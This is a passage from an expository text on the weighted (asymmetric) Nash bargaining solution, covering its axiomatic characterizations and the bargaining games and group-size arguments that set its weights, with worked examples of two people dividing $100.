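4. All agreements that leave neither player below zero therefore lie inside the triangle. The rule picks (a, 1 − a) from the triangle, so by IIA it picks the same point from this smaller set. The agreements left out give some player less than zero, so strict individual rationality prevents the rule from picking them, and by IIA its choice from the whole of S is also (a, 1 − a). By scale invariance, its choice in the original units is m.

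So once we know how a rule divides $1 between two risk-neutral people who get nothing if they disagree, we know what it does in every convex problem. A rule that gives them 50 cents each must be the symmetric Nash solution. An arbitrator who would give one of them 70 cents must also give that player a weight of 0.7 in every other convex problem.

Economists usually call the weight a "bargaining power", an interpretation that Qin and colleagues trace to Martin Shubik in 1959. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, says only that the weights could be interpreted this way. The proof doesn't justify any particular value of a, because a is derived from the rule's own choice.

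### What the weight does to Ann and Ben

If risk-neutral Ann gets x of the $100 and Ben, whose utility is the square root of his money, gets the rest, the weighted Nash solution maximizes

x^a × (100 − x)^((1 − a)/2).

Comparing percentage changes, as with equal weights, gives a/x = (1 − a)/(2(100 − x)), so Ann's share in dollars is

x = 100 × 2a/(1 + a).

| Ann's weight | Ann's and Ben's money | What two risk-neutral players would get |
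|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $50 and $50 | $33.33 and $66.67 |
| 1/2 | $66.67 and $33.33 | $50 and $50 |
| 2/3 | $80 and $20 | $66.67 and $33.33 |
| 0.99 | $99.50 and $0.50 | $99 and $1 |

We can check the third step of the proof with a = 2/3. Dividing Ann's utility by 120 and Ben's by about 13.4 moves the $80/$20 split to (2/3, 1/3). An equal split moves to about (0.42, 0.53), with a sum of 0.94, and a $90/$10 split moves to about (0.75, 0.24), with a sum of 0.99. Both points are below the line where the coordinates add up to 1.

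A weight of 1/3 gives Ann and Ben equal money, because Ben's extra weight exactly makes up for his risk aversion. But a fixed weight offsets only a particular degree of risk aversion, so it won't satisfy an arbitrator who thinks that risk aversion should not cost anyone money. The same weight would give a risk-neutral Ben $66.67, and it would give him only $33.33 if his utility were the fourth root of his money. In *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions*, de Koster, Peters and colleagues (1983) proved more generally that a player never loses when the opponent becomes more risk averse, if the rule satisfies efficiency, scale invariance, IIA and individual rationality.

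### Why the agreement is efficient

The proof used efficiency, which was not one of the three axioms. Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that efficiency follows from those axioms.

Suppose a rule gives two risk-neutral players $40 each when they have $100 to divide, wasting the other $20. If they have only $80, $40 each is still possible, and every division of $80 was also possible with $100, so IIA requires the rule to pick $40 each again. But the $80 problem is the $100 problem with every payoff multiplied by 0.8, so scale invariance requires $32 each. A rule that satisfies both axioms therefore cannot divide the $100 this way.

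Roth's proof applies the same argument to any inefficient choice. If a rule picks gains z when some agreement t is at least as good for both players and better for one, we scale down each player's utility just enough to move t onto z. With the standard assumption that players can throw utility away, the scaled-down set fits inside the original and contains z. IIA then requires the rule to pick z from the scaled-down set, but scale invariance requires it to pick gains that are smaller for at least one player.

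Roth used this result to replace efficiency with strict individual rationality in Nash's theorem. He observed that people generally consider individual rationality more elementary than a requirement on the players as a group. The proof does not use symmetry, so it also works for weighted rules. Given the result, someone who expects negotiators to waste money must reject scale invariance, IIA or strict individual rationality, because dropping efficiency from the list is not enough.

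The word "strict" matters because zero multiplied by 0.8 is still zero, so the argument fails when the rule gives both players zero. A rule that always selects disagreement satisfies scale invariance and IIA, and leaves nobody worse off than at d.

### Rules that give everything to one player

De Koster and colleagues proved that if we require efficiency but only ask that neither player do worse than at d, the only solutions that satisfy the axioms are the weighted Nash solutions and two dictatorial ones. Player 1's dictatorial solution is the agreement player 1 likes best among the efficient ones that leave player 2 no worse off than at d. Player 2's is defined the same way, with the roles reversed. Ann's dictatorial solution would give her all $100.

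A dictatorial solution can still give the other player something. If a law caps Ann's share at $60, her dictatorial solution gives her $60 and Ben $40, because an efficient rule leaves none of the money unused. Setting a = 1 in the weighted product would not determine Ben's share, because his gain would no longer affect the product.

A tiny change in the problem can also greatly change the outcome under these rules. Suppose Ann and Ben can each have a utility of 100 at the same time. Ann's dictatorial solution gives them both 100. Now suppose Ann could get 100.01 if Ben got nothing, and the players can also use lotteries between this and the original agreement. The dictatorial solution then gives Ben nothing so that Ann can gain 0.01. De Koster and colleagues show that requiring continuity, meaning that a small change in the problem can change the outcome only slightly, rules out both dictatorial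 solutions and keeps all the weighted ones.

Not every statement of the theorem excludes dictators. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, describe Kalai's axioms as weak efficiency, scale invariance and IIA, but both dictatorial solutions satisfy all three. Strict individual rationality excludes them, but it does little to protect the weaker player. If Ann's weight is 0.99, Ben gets 50 cents and the rule still satisfies every axiom.

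Dictatorial outcomes are useful for prediction. Anbarci and Sun point out that in many labour-market models, firms post a wage that workers can only accept or reject. This is the dictatorial solution with the firm as dictator.

### Other axioms for the same rules

Kalai's theorem characterizes the whole family of weighted rules, while Anbarci and Sun found axioms for each weight separately. They keep IIA and add weighted midpoint domination, which requires that each player get at least their expected payoff from a lottery in which player 1 dictates the outcome with probability a and player 2 does so with probability 1 − a.

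When a = 2/3, the lottery gives Ann all $100 with probability 2/3 and Ben all $100 with probability 1/3. Ann's expected utility is 66.67 and Ben's is 3.33. The $80/$20 split gives them utilities of 80 and 4.47, so both prefer it to the lottery.

The line that touches S at the weighted maximizer, as in the third step above, forms the upper edge of a triangle. In that triangle, the expected result of the lottery is the weighted maximizer. No agreement in the triangle is better for both players, so the rule must choose the weighted maximizer there and, by IIA, in S as well. This argument needs neither scale invariance nor a separate efficiency axiom. People can also think about a proposed weight by asking whether they would accept those odds of being the dictator. But the axiom specifies the weight, so it cannot justify one weight over another.

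Shiran Rachmilevitch has looked for weaker substitutes for individual rationality. In *A characterization of the asymmetric Nash solution* (2015), he combined IIA and scale invariance with moderate collective rationality. This axiom is weaker than Roth's strict condition but stronger than the one Anbarci and Sun combined with symmetry to obtain Nash's solution in *Weakest collective rationality and the Nash bargaining solution* (2011). In *Nash bargaining with (almost) no rationality* (2015), Rachmilevitch used IIA, scale invariance, continuity and conflict-freeness, which says that if both players can have their best outcomes at the same time, the rule must choose that agreement. Conflict-freeness excludes rules that always choose disagreement. Continuity is needed to exclude dictatorial rules, which satisfy conflict-freeness because a dictator would also choose that agreement.

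All these derivations assume IIA, the most disputed of Nash's axioms, so they give someone who rejects IIA no reason to accept a weighted Nash solution, whatever the weights. The symmetric solution, however, can be derived without IIA. In *No individual priorities and the Nash bargaining solution*, Rachmilevitch derived it by requiring that the rule never select disagreement, that it satisfy scale invariance, and that the players receive equal payoffs whenever swapping their payoffs in the chosen agreement would also be feasible.

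If the rule picked an agreement whose product of gains over d was not the largest available, S would contain other agreements with the same product. For any of these, we could choose units in which its payoffs are those of the chosen agreement swapped between the players, which the axiom forbids. So the chosen agreement must have the largest product. An advocate of unequal weights cannot use this argument, because it depends on a strong form of equal treatment.

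A newer approach weakens IIA. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) describes Nakamura's weaker axiom, which applies only if each player's maximum utility stays the same when the set of agreements shrinks. A law capping one player's share at $40 changes that player's maximum, so the solution could change. The resulting solutions in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) still use weighted products, but of normalized utilities. For some other rules, dropping symmetry is not enough to derive the weighted versions. Peitler found that those of the relative utilitarian solution also require an axiom of continuity.

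### When no single agreement treats the players alike

The third step of the proof requires S to be convex, but S may not be convex if the players can't use lotteries. Symmetry can then conflict with efficiency. In Peitler's example, the only agreements are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), so a rule that must select a single outcome either favours one player or selects disagreement, which gives both players zero.

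A coin toss would give each player an expected utility of 0.95. But Qin and colleagues note that a random agreement can cause a new conflict once the players know the result, and that lotteries may be unrealistic in some applications.

One response, Peitler's, is to let the rule select both agreements. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, explain that Nash's symmetry axiom combines two requirements. The one they call anonymity, which Peitler kept, requires the selected set to be symmetric whenever S is. The other, equity, requires every selected agreement to give the players equal utility. Selecting both (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) satisfies anonymity but not equity. Selecting both is reasonable for someone judging which agreements are acceptable, but the players still have to settle on one.

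A rule that must select a single agreement needs a way to break ties. Qin, Tan and Wong (2023), in *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, showed that, on suitable classes of non-convex problems, every single-valued rule satisfying strict individual rationality, scale invariance and IIA works in rounds. The first round maximizes a weighted Nash product. If several agreements tie, the next round maximizes a product with different weights among those agreements. With two players, the second round can always be simplified to choosing the tied agreement that is best for one fixed player.

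In Peitler's example, equal first-round weights produce a tie because both products are 0.9. If ties go to player 1, the rule selects (1, 0.9). Ties never occur on convex problems, so there the rule is identical to the symmetric Nash solution. Its bias is therefore the smallest that still gives an efficient answer in this example. A first-round weight of 0.51 for player 1 would also select (1, 0.9), but it would favour player 1 on convex problems too.

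### Bargaining without lotteries

Many non-convex problems don't cause this trouble. Qin, Shi and Tan consider two firms that sell the same product and can agree on a price and on how much each will sell, but can't pay each other, perhaps because payments would attract antitrust scrutiny. Total sales are 20 minus the price. Firm 1 produces at no cost, and firm 2 at a cost of 10 per unit. Firm 1 could earn 100 if it were the only seller, and firm 2 could earn 25 if it were. A coin toss between these outcomes would give them 50 and 12.5 on average. But without a coin toss, an agreement that gives firm 2 a profit of 12.5 leaves firm 1 with at most about 40, because firm 2's production is so expensive. S is therefore not convex.

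The weighted Nash solution still gives a single answer. At any fixed price, each firm's profit is proportional to its sales, so dividing the sales is like dividing the triangle in the proof, and firm 1's share of total sales equals its weight, a. With equal weights, the firms charge about 13.90 and sell the same amount, and their profits are about 42.4 and 11.9.

Qin and colleagues found exactly how far the theorem extends. They call a problem log-convex if, when the players' possible pairs of gains are plotted on logarithmic scales, the set is convex and its efficient boundary has no straight stretch that slopes downward. Every weight then gives a unique answer. The two firms' problem is log-convex. On any larger class of problems that meets some mild technical conditions, the axioms and the choice in the triangle no longer determine the rule.

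In one of their examples that fails the test, the efficient boundary runs in straight lines from (1, 0) to (0.3, 0.2) to (0, 1). When player 1's weight is about 0.561, the very different agreements (0.56, 0.13) and (0.21, 0.44) tie. Two rules can break such ties in favour of different players and still both satisfy the axioms and divide the triangle in the same way.

The result is also very sensitive to the weight near 0.561. A weight of 0.55 gives (0.21, 0.45), while a weight of 0.57 gives (0.57, 0.12), which cuts player 2's utility by almost three-quarters. Few people could defend choosing 0.57 rather than 0.55, so anyone applying a weighted rule without lotteries should try nearby weights before relying on the answer.

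### Using a range of weights

Nakada and Nakamura designed their coarse Nash solutions for cases where no single standard determines which agreement to choose, such as when people can't agree on one measure of bargaining power. These solutions can select more than one agreement.

Their argument starts with an objection to the version of IIA usually applied to rules that select sets. Suppose a rule selects both an equal agreement with low utilities and an unequal one with a high total, because neither seems clearly better. A new agreement then becomes available that is better for everyone than the equal one but has a lower total than the unequal one. It seems sensible to drop the old equal agreement and keep the other two. The usual axiom forbids this because, when the set of available agreements grows, the rule must keep either all of its original choices or none of them.

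Nakada and Nakamura replaced this axiom with two weaker ones and kept efficiency, scale invariance and continuity. Only the coarse Nash solutions satisfy all of these axioms. Each solution defines which changes count as improvements, based on the proportional changes in the players' gains. A change that benefits both players always counts as an improvement, and a change that benefits neither never does. Two improvements made one after the other must together count as an improvement. The solution selects every agreement that no available alternative improves on.

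Under one such standard, a change is an improvement only if it raises the weighted product for every weight in a given range. If the range is 1/3 to 2/3, Ann and Ben could choose any efficient split that gives Ann between $50 and $80. Under another standard, a change is an improvement if it benefits both players or raises the ordinary Nash product by more than a set percentage. If that percentage is 10%, two risk-neutral players dividing $100 could choose any efficient split that gives each of them at least about $35.

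A coarse rule always allows the choices of at least one weighted Nash solution. If its standard for improvement treats the players alike, it also allows the choices of the symmetric Nash solution. An arbitrator who uses such a standard may therefore allow Ann $80 and Ben $20, but must also allow Ann $66.67 and Ben $33.33.

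## Setting the weights from how the bargaining proceeds

One way to choose the weight that the axioms leave open is to model the negotiation as a game, with rules about who may make an offer, when, and what happens after a refusal. An analyst works out how rational players would play the game, then looks for the weight at which the weighted Nash solution picks the same agreement. Economists call this approach the Nash program, because Nash tried it in 1953 with his game of simultaneous demands. A weight found this way reflects a feature of the negotiation, such as how eager each side is to finish.

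### Taking turns

Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known game of this kind in 1982. Two players have $100 to divide. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 accepts or refuses. After a refusal, a round passes and player 2 proposes. They keep taking turns, with no limit on the number of rounds. Earlier offers are not binding. If the players never agree, both get nothing.

A dollar is worth less to each player the later it arrives. A player's discount factor is the value today of a dollar that arrives one round later. Suppose player 1's is D1 = 0.95 and player 2's is D2 = 0.90, so player 1 is more patient, and suppose each player's utility is proportional to the dollars they receive.

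Player 1 might announce that they will accept no less than $80. If player 2 believed this, their best reply would be to accept $20, and the result would again be Schelling's pair. But Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, like Schelling, doubt that bargainers can often commit themselves this way. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would want to abandon at any point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. This rules out threats that a player would not carry out.

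Let x be player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and y player 1's share when player 2 proposes. A proposer offers exactly what the other player could get by refusing, since the other would refuse less and there is no reason to offer more. If player 1 refuses, player 1 gets x a round later, so y = D1 × x. If player 2 refuses, player 2 gets 1 − y a round later, so 1 − x = D2 × (1 − y). Putting the first equation into the second gives

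x = (1 − D2)/(1 − D1 × D2).

With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, this is 0.10/0.145, or about 0.69. Player 1 gets $68.97 when proposing first and $65.52, a share of about 0.655, when responding. Player 2 accepts $31.03 because a refusal would bring $34.48 one round later, which is worth $31.03 now. The players agree at once, but the split depends on how much each would lose by waiting.

Adding a deadline helps show why there is no other equilibrium. If the game has only one round, player 1 takes all $100. If it has two, player 2 could take everything in the second round, which is worth $90 to them in the first, so player 1 keeps only $10. Player 1 gets $95.50 with three rounds and $18.55 with four. As rounds are added, player 1's share approaches $68.97 from below when the number of rounds is even and from above when it is odd, reaching $65.96 with 40 rounds and $70.32 with 41.

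The same numbers limit what can happen without a deadline. Player 2 can never get more than $100 by refusing, so player 1 can always keep at least $10. Player 2 must then leave player 1 at least $9.50 when proposing, and can get at most $90.50. That raises player 1's minimum to $18.55, and repeating the argument raises it toward a limit of $68.97. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein give a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that uses these bounds to reach the limit in one step.

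### From discount factors to a weight

Player 1 gains $3.45 by going first in this example because time passes between offers. Suppose each round lasts ten days. The table shows what happens if the same two players can respond to each other faster.

| Time between offers | Player 1's money when proposing first | Player 1's money when responding first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $68.97 | $65.52 |
| 5 days | $68.12 | $66.39 |
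| 1 day | $67.43 | $67.08 |
| Close to none | $67.26 | $67.26 |

The limit depends on the players' discount rates, r1 and r2, which measure how fast a delayed dollar loses value for each of them. If T is the time between offers, D1 is e^(−r1 × T), and D2 is e^(−r2 × T). As T shrinks, player 1's share approaches

r2/(r1 + r2).

Here the rates are about 0.51% and 1.05% a day, and player 1's share is 0.673. Two players with linear utilities who get nothing if they fail to agree divide the money in proportion to their weights, so 0.673 is also player 1's weight.

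Curved utilities lead to the same weight. Player 1's utility from the agreement reached when player 2 proposes is e^(−r1 × T) times its value when player 1 proposes. Likewise, player 2's utility when player 1 proposes is e^(−r2 × T) times its value when player 2 proposes. If we raise player 1's utility to the power 1/r1 and player 2's to the power 1/r2, both factors become e^(−T), so the product of the two powers is the same at both agreements. The agreement with the largest product lies between these two on the boundary of S, and both converge to it as T shrinks. This is the weighted Nash solution, with weights in the ratio 1/r1 to 1/r2.

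But the weight depends partly on which utility function we use to represent a player's preferences. Suppose player 2's discount rate is twice player 1's. A weight of 2/3 for player 1 then gives player 1 $66.67 and player 2 $33.33. We can instead take the square root of player 2's utility for every dated sum of money. This leaves player 2's ranking of those sums unchanged, but it halves player 2's discount rate and replaces a linear utility function with a square root. Both players now have the same discount rate, so their weights are equal, and the symmetric Nash solution gives the same split.

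Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein make this point in general terms. If the utilities are constructed to reflect the players' impatience, the limit of Rubinstein's game is the symmetric Nash solution. The arithmetic is the same as for Ann and Ben, although this square root describes impatience, not attitudes to gambles. An analyst can therefore represent a difference in patience in the weight or in S, but not in both.

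Rubinstein's result also depends on whether delay costs the players a percentage or a fixed amount. Suppose each round of delay costs player 1 $1 and player 2 $2. If player 1 proposes first, player 1 gets the whole $100. If we swap the costs, player 1 gets only $1. With equal costs there are many equilibria, and in some of them the players agree only after a delay. A small difference in costs can decide nearly the whole split, and a moderate weight such as 0.6 would describe none of these cases well.

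A different problem arises when money can't be divided finely. If two players must divide a dollar in whole cents, and they share a discount factor above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium outcome. Faster offers push discount factors towards 1, so very rapid bargaining over whole cents is as indeterminate as Schelling thought bargaining was in general, and a sign on the blackboard could settle it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein judge that people usually distinguish sums of money more finely than degrees of impatience. If this psychological claim is right, the equilibrium division is still unique and can be used to set the weight.

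### Impatience or fear of a breakdown

People also settle because they are afraid that the talks will collapse. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared two versions of the alternating-offers game. In one, the players are impatient. In the other, they don't mind waiting, but every refusal carries some chance that an outside event will end the negotiation for good. Each version has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, which approaches a Nash solution as the delay between offers, or the chance of breakdown after each refusal, shrinks to zero. The utilities and disagreement point that define the Nash solution differ between the two versions.

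| Pressure to settle | What the utilities must describe | Disagreement point | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | Choices between money now and money later | What the players get if they argue forever | In the ratio 1/r1 to 1/r2, or equal if the utilities already include the difference in patience |
| Risk of breakdown | Choices between lotteries | What the players get if the talks collapse | Equal |

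In the breakdown version, the talks can actually collapse, a risk missing from the usual explanation of Ben's small share. If each refusal has a 10% chance of ending the talks, risk-neutral Ann gets $70.11 when she proposes first and $63.10 when Ben does. At 1%, she gets $67.00 and $66.33, already close to her $66.67 in the symmetric Nash solution.

When the players are impatient and talks may also break down, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein find weights in the ratio 1/(L + r1) to 1/(L + r2), where L is the rate at which talks break down and r1 and r2 are the players' discount rates. With discount rates of 5% and 10% a year and no risk of breakdown, the more patient player's weight is 0.667. It falls to 0.571 if talks last ten years on average before breaking down, and to 0.512 if they last one year. When talks could easily break down, an ordinary difference in patience therefore justifies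 very little departure from equal weights.

The disagreement point also changes, because players must wait for the collapse to receive their collapse payoffs. A payoff of b on collapse counts as b × L/(L + r). If the patient player would get $30 on collapse, this counts as $20 in the ten-year case and $28.57 in the one-year case.

The predicted deal between the same two people can depend on whether they fear a breakdown or dislike delay, so an analyst has to know which applies before using their caution about risk to predict it. *The Time-Preference Nash Solution* (Dagan, Volij and Winter, 2001) considers bargainers who follow Yaari's dual theory of choice under risk. For example, one might value a 50% chance of $100 at about $35, and the other at $12.50. The first gets $66.67 of every $100 if they fear a breakdown, but they split the money evenly if they instead dislike delay equally.

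### Who makes the offers

In alternating offers, both players get regular turns to propose. If only one of them may propose, patience no longer affects the split. Osborne and Rubinstein's (2005) lecture notes, *Modeling Bargaining*, show that when delay is costly and player 1 makes every offer, player 1 gets everything, even if player 1 is very impatient and player 2 is not. Player 2 would accept any positive amount, because refusing leads only to another offer from player 1. With a deadline that fixes the number of rounds, whoever makes the last offer gets the whole sum if delay costs nothing.

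Between these extremes are games in which a lottery picks the proposer in each round. Suppose player 1 has a 70% chance of being picked, and each refusal has a 10% chance of ending the talks. Player 1 expects $70 on average, and player 2 expects $30. When player 1 proposes, player 2 accepts $27 (90% of $30), and player 1 keeps $73. When player 2 proposes, player 1 accepts $63 (90% of $70). Weighted by the chances of 70% and 30%, player 1's two amounts average $70, so the expectations were correct.

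In this example player 1's expected share equals the chance of being picked, whatever the risk of breakdown. Anbarci and Sun cite several models, published between 2008 and 2011, that extend the result to more players and to utilities other than money. As the risk of breakdown vanishes, the outcome approaches the weighted Nash solution, and each player's weight is that player's chance of proposing. (These models assume that the players ignore the history of earlier offers.)

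A player's chance of proposing is easier to interpret than a bare weight, and an observer might even be able to count how often each player makes an offer. But that chance depends on a rule that someone chose. Binmore and Eguia (2017), in *Bargaining with Outside Options*, ask why a legislature would adopt a rule that picks the first proposer at random, when that proposer does very well in the standard models. They cite work suggesting that incumbents favour rules giving senior members more power to propose, because voters then have a reason to re-elect incumbents. This explains where such a weight comes from, but it does not make the weight look fairer.

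A derivation is also no use to an analyst whose other assumptions contradict it. Anbarci and Sun found this problem in economic models of job search and of trade with money. Many of these models use unequal weights, a practice the 1986 result encouraged. But to keep the mathematics simple, everyone in the models is given the same discount rate, which removes the difference in patience that was supposed to produce the unequal weights.

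Anbarci and Sun offer a different game. Player 1 proposes a split. Player 2 names a rival split and a probability p that the talks continue. If they do continue, player 1 chooses between the rival split and the original proposal scaled down by the factor p^((1 − a)/a). The outcome is the weighted Nash solution with weight a. The modeller doesn't have to invent differences in patience, but does have to write the value of a into the rules. To defend a weight of 2/3 this way, the modeller needs a reason to think that real bargainers face an exponent of 1/2.

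### Memory, tolerance and toughness

In a model that H. Peyton Young published in 1993, the weights come from how much people know about past bargains. Members of two populations meet in pairs and make simultaneous demands. Each looks up a sample of earlier deals and usually makes the demand that would do best against them, but occasionally makes a mistake. In the long run one division prevails most of the time, and it is close to a weighted Nash solution with weights proportional to the sample sizes. If members of one population look up 20 deals and members of the other look up 10, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. An odd deal makes up a larger part of a small sample, so a run of mistakes more easily persuades the less informed side to lower its demands.

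In *Bargaining via Weber's law*, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024) start from a psychological law that people notice a change in how heavy or loud something is only if it exceeds some fixed percentage. They assume that bargainers treat utility similarly, so each will tolerate losing up to a certain percentage of a proposed gain. When both percentages are small, the players end up close to a weighted Nash solution. If player 1 tolerates losses of 1% and player 2 tolerates losses of 2%, player 1's weight is 2/3. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan think that the weighted solution has no meaning without some mechanism like this, because arbitrary weights can produce any efficient split. They are right about prediction, but an arbitrator could have moral reasons for a weight that no mechanism would generate.

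Other procedures restore equal treatment. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player chooses how tough to be. Being tougher wins a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. A player with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which makes the shares more equal. The only equilibrium is an exact 50–50 split, whereas Rubinstein's first proposer gets slightly more. In Rasmusen's first example the talks fail half the time, but he shows that different assumptions can make the failure rate arbitrarily small. He assumes that equal toughness is equally effective for both players, and the shares become unequal if he gives one of them more bargaining strength.

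A procedure can lead to a solution outside the Nash family. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game by Hervé Moulin in which the players first bid for the right to make the opening proposal. Its equilibrium is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the efficient agreement that gives both players the same fraction of their largest possible gain. The three economists doubt that such an auction counts as bargaining in the usual sense. If it does, an analyst who looks only for the right weight is wrong to assume that the outcome of bargaining must be a weighted Nash solution.

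### Why an outside option is not a disagreement point

Suppose two equally patient players have $100 to divide, and player 1 could leave at any time and take $30 elsewhere. If d is set at (30, 0), the symmetric Nash solution gives player 1 $65 and player 2 $35. Economists set d this way for years, particularly in models of wages. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, called the practice naive, and their laboratory results fit a different prediction better.

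In the alternating-offers game, the $30 makes no difference. Player 1 would get about $50 by staying even without the option, so player 2 has no reason to fear that player 1 will leave for $30. The option matters only if it is worth more than $50. If it is worth $60, player 2 has to offer $60 to keep player 1 from leaving, but has no reason to offer more. Economists call this the outside-option principle, or the "deal-me-out" rule.

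| Player 1's outside option | Split if we treat the option as the disagreement payoff | Split under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 and $50 | $50 and $50 |
| $30 | $65 and $35 | $50 and $50 |
| $50 | $75 and $25 | $50 and $50 |
| $60 | $80 and $20 | $60 and $40 |
| $80 | $90 and $10 | $80 and $20 |

In the correct procedure, which Binmore and Eguia describe, the disagreement point d is what the players get during a permanent deadlock. Outside options remove from S every agreement that pays a player less than that player could get by leaving. An option of $30 removes only agreements the rule would not have chosen, so by IIA the choice stays the same. The size at which an option starts to matter depends on the weights. If player 1's weight is 2/3, player 1's option matters only when it exceeds $66.67.

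The same $30 does belong in d if player 1 receives it while the dispute continues. For example, if a striking worker earns $30 a day from odd jobs and the parties are dividing $100 a day, the disagreement point is (30, 0), and the worker gets $65 and the employer $35. A standing offer of another job at $30 a day, by contrast, is an outside option and has no effect on the split. The $30 also belongs in d if player 1 receives it only when some outside event ends the talks, and the risk of that event is the main reason to settle. Someone checking a bargaining model should therefore ask when a player would receive the fallback payoff, as well as how large it is.

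An outside option can also be the disagreement payoff, depending on the bargaining procedure. In Nash's demand game, incompatible demands end the negotiation and leave the players with only their outside options. Binmore and Eguia accept treating outside options this way in that game, but argue that alternating offers describe wage bargaining much better, since an employer who hears a "final" offer can usually refuse it and make a counteroffer.

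The principle is less secure when the rules change slightly. In the basic game, a player can leave only after refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to keep that player from leaving. Shaked found that if players can instead leave after the other side refuses, as in a fast telephone market, there are several equilibria, and the threat to leave is credible in only some of them.

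The 50–50 prediction is also weaker when the outside option depends on a deal with someone else than when it is fixed and certain. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can deal with either of two buyers. Suppose one buyer values the item at $100 and the other, who is the seller's outside option, values it at $30. The principle predicts a sale to the first buyer at about $50, and this is what happens if strategies depend only on the current situation and not on past offers. Without that restriction, when the players are very patient, any price from $50 to $100 is possible, and the sale may be late or go to the buyer who values the item less.

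### Using a derived weight to predict or to arbitrate

All of these derivations show what rational players will agree on, given particular rules and what the players lose by disagreeing. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein say that such a theory is only peripherally relevant to which agreement would be just, or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute.

Differences in patience illustrate the distinction between predicting a settlement and arbitrating one. Suppose A and B have jointly won $10,000 and must agree on how to divide it. B has rent due on Friday, so B's discount rate is four times A's. If impatience is the only pressure to settle, A's weight is 0.8, and the predicted split is $8,000 for A and $2,000 for B. That prediction may well be right, but an arbitrator who used the same weight would be giving B less because B needs the money sooner. The arbitrator's decision also ends the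 waiting, which removes the pressure to settle that gave A an advantage in the talks.

The predicted split can still limit what an arbitrator achieves. If A can decline arbitration and go back to bargaining with B, A will reject any award below $8,000. The disagreement point is then $8,000 for A and $2,000 for B, because that is what they get without the arbitrator, and nothing remains to divide. Applying a weight of 0.8 as well would count A's patience twice. An arbitrator who thinks the predicted split is unfair needs the power to impose a different one, or a way to make B less hurried, such as an advance on the rent.

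A derived weight such as 0.8 records a difference between the players that the description in dollars left out. It doesn't show that one player deserves better treatment than the other. Under Rubinstein's rules, B would get $8,000 if A were the one with rent due. If we swap the discount rates and the order of proposals along with S and d, the results swap too, so the theory treats A and B alike once we describe them fully. Someone who proposes 0.8 should therefore be able to name the difference and the procedure through which it affects the result, rather than say only that A is the stronger bargainer.

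## Setting the weights from numbers, contributions or degrees of belief

People also ask for extra weight for reasons unrelated to who can hold out longer. A negotiator who represents two hundred tenants may want more weight than a single landlord, and an investor who supplied three-quarters of the money may want three-quarters of the weight. An arbitrator can consider such claims without penalizing anyone for being less able to wait. But someone has to supply a principle for converting the number of tenants into an exponent.

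### Counting the people on each side

Kalai gave a principle for numbers in the same 1977 paper that characterized the weighted Nash solutions. Replace player 1 with m identical copies and player 2 with n identical copies. Every agreement gives each copy of player 1 the same gain, g1, and each copy of player 2 the same gain, g2, and everyone has to consent. The symmetric Nash solution for a larger group maximizes the product of everybody's gains, which here is

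g1^m × g2^n.

Taking the (m + n)th root doesn't change which agreement has the largest product, and it turns the exponents into m/(m + n) and n/(m + n). So the symmetric solution for the whole crowd picks the same agreement as a two-player solution with weights in the ratio m to n. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, calls the whole numbers m and n the players' "clout". Any fractional weight corresponds to some number of copies of each player, and large enough crowds can approximate irrational weights as closely as we like.

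With two Anns and one Ben, the Anns' weight is 2/3 and their side gets $80 to Ben's $20, whereas a single Ann would get $66.67. Both Anns enjoy the full $80 here, as two flatmates would enjoy an $80 heater. If they have to share the money, their side still gets $80, because halving a linear utility only multiplies the product by a constant. But each Ann then gets $40, less than she would get facing Ben alone.

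Kalai's argument is attractive because it gives each of the three people equal weight, and the sides' weights differ because one side has two people. Anyone who thinks that a weight of 2/3 is biased towards the Anns has to explain why the second Ann should not count. This seems a good reason for an unequal weight when an arbitrator is deciding on something that everyone on a side will share, such as the heating in a block of flats.

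Group size is a much worse reason for unequal weights when the solution is meant as a prediction, because every copy of a player in Kalai's model can veto the agreement. Suppose 1,000 workers and one employer have $100 to divide and all have linear utilities. The workers' combined weight is 1,000/1,001, which leaves the employer with about 10 cents. Nobody would expect this split in real wage talks, where one union negotiator faces one employer and each has one veto.

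### When joining forces makes people worse off

Bargaining as a group can even be a disadvantage. Suppose three risk-neutral people have $100 to divide and all three must agree. The symmetric Nash solution gives each $33.33. If two of them merge and send one negotiator, and the symmetric solution treats the pair as one bargainer, the pair gets $50, or $25 each, and the third person gets the other $50. This is the joint-bargaining paradox, which Imai and Watanabe credit to Harsanyi's 1977 work.

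Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, extend Nash's solution to bargaining between coalitions. They treat a coalition as an institutional player and build its preferences out of its members' preferences. Under their solution, forming a coalition doesn't pay in pure bargaining, where there is no surplus unless everyone agrees. The merged pair has given up one of its two vetoes and received nothing for it. (Imai and Watanabe report an exception, a pure bargaining problem in which a coalition may help its members.)

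Weighting by numbers would remove the paradox, since a merged pair with a weight of 2/3 gets $66.67, or $33.33 each, as before. An arbitrator has a practical reason to weight this way, because if each seat at the table carried the same weight, a company could increase its share by sending two subsidiaries instead of one negotiator. But someone predicting the outcome can't assume that the merged pair will have a weight of 2/3, since that is what is in doubt.

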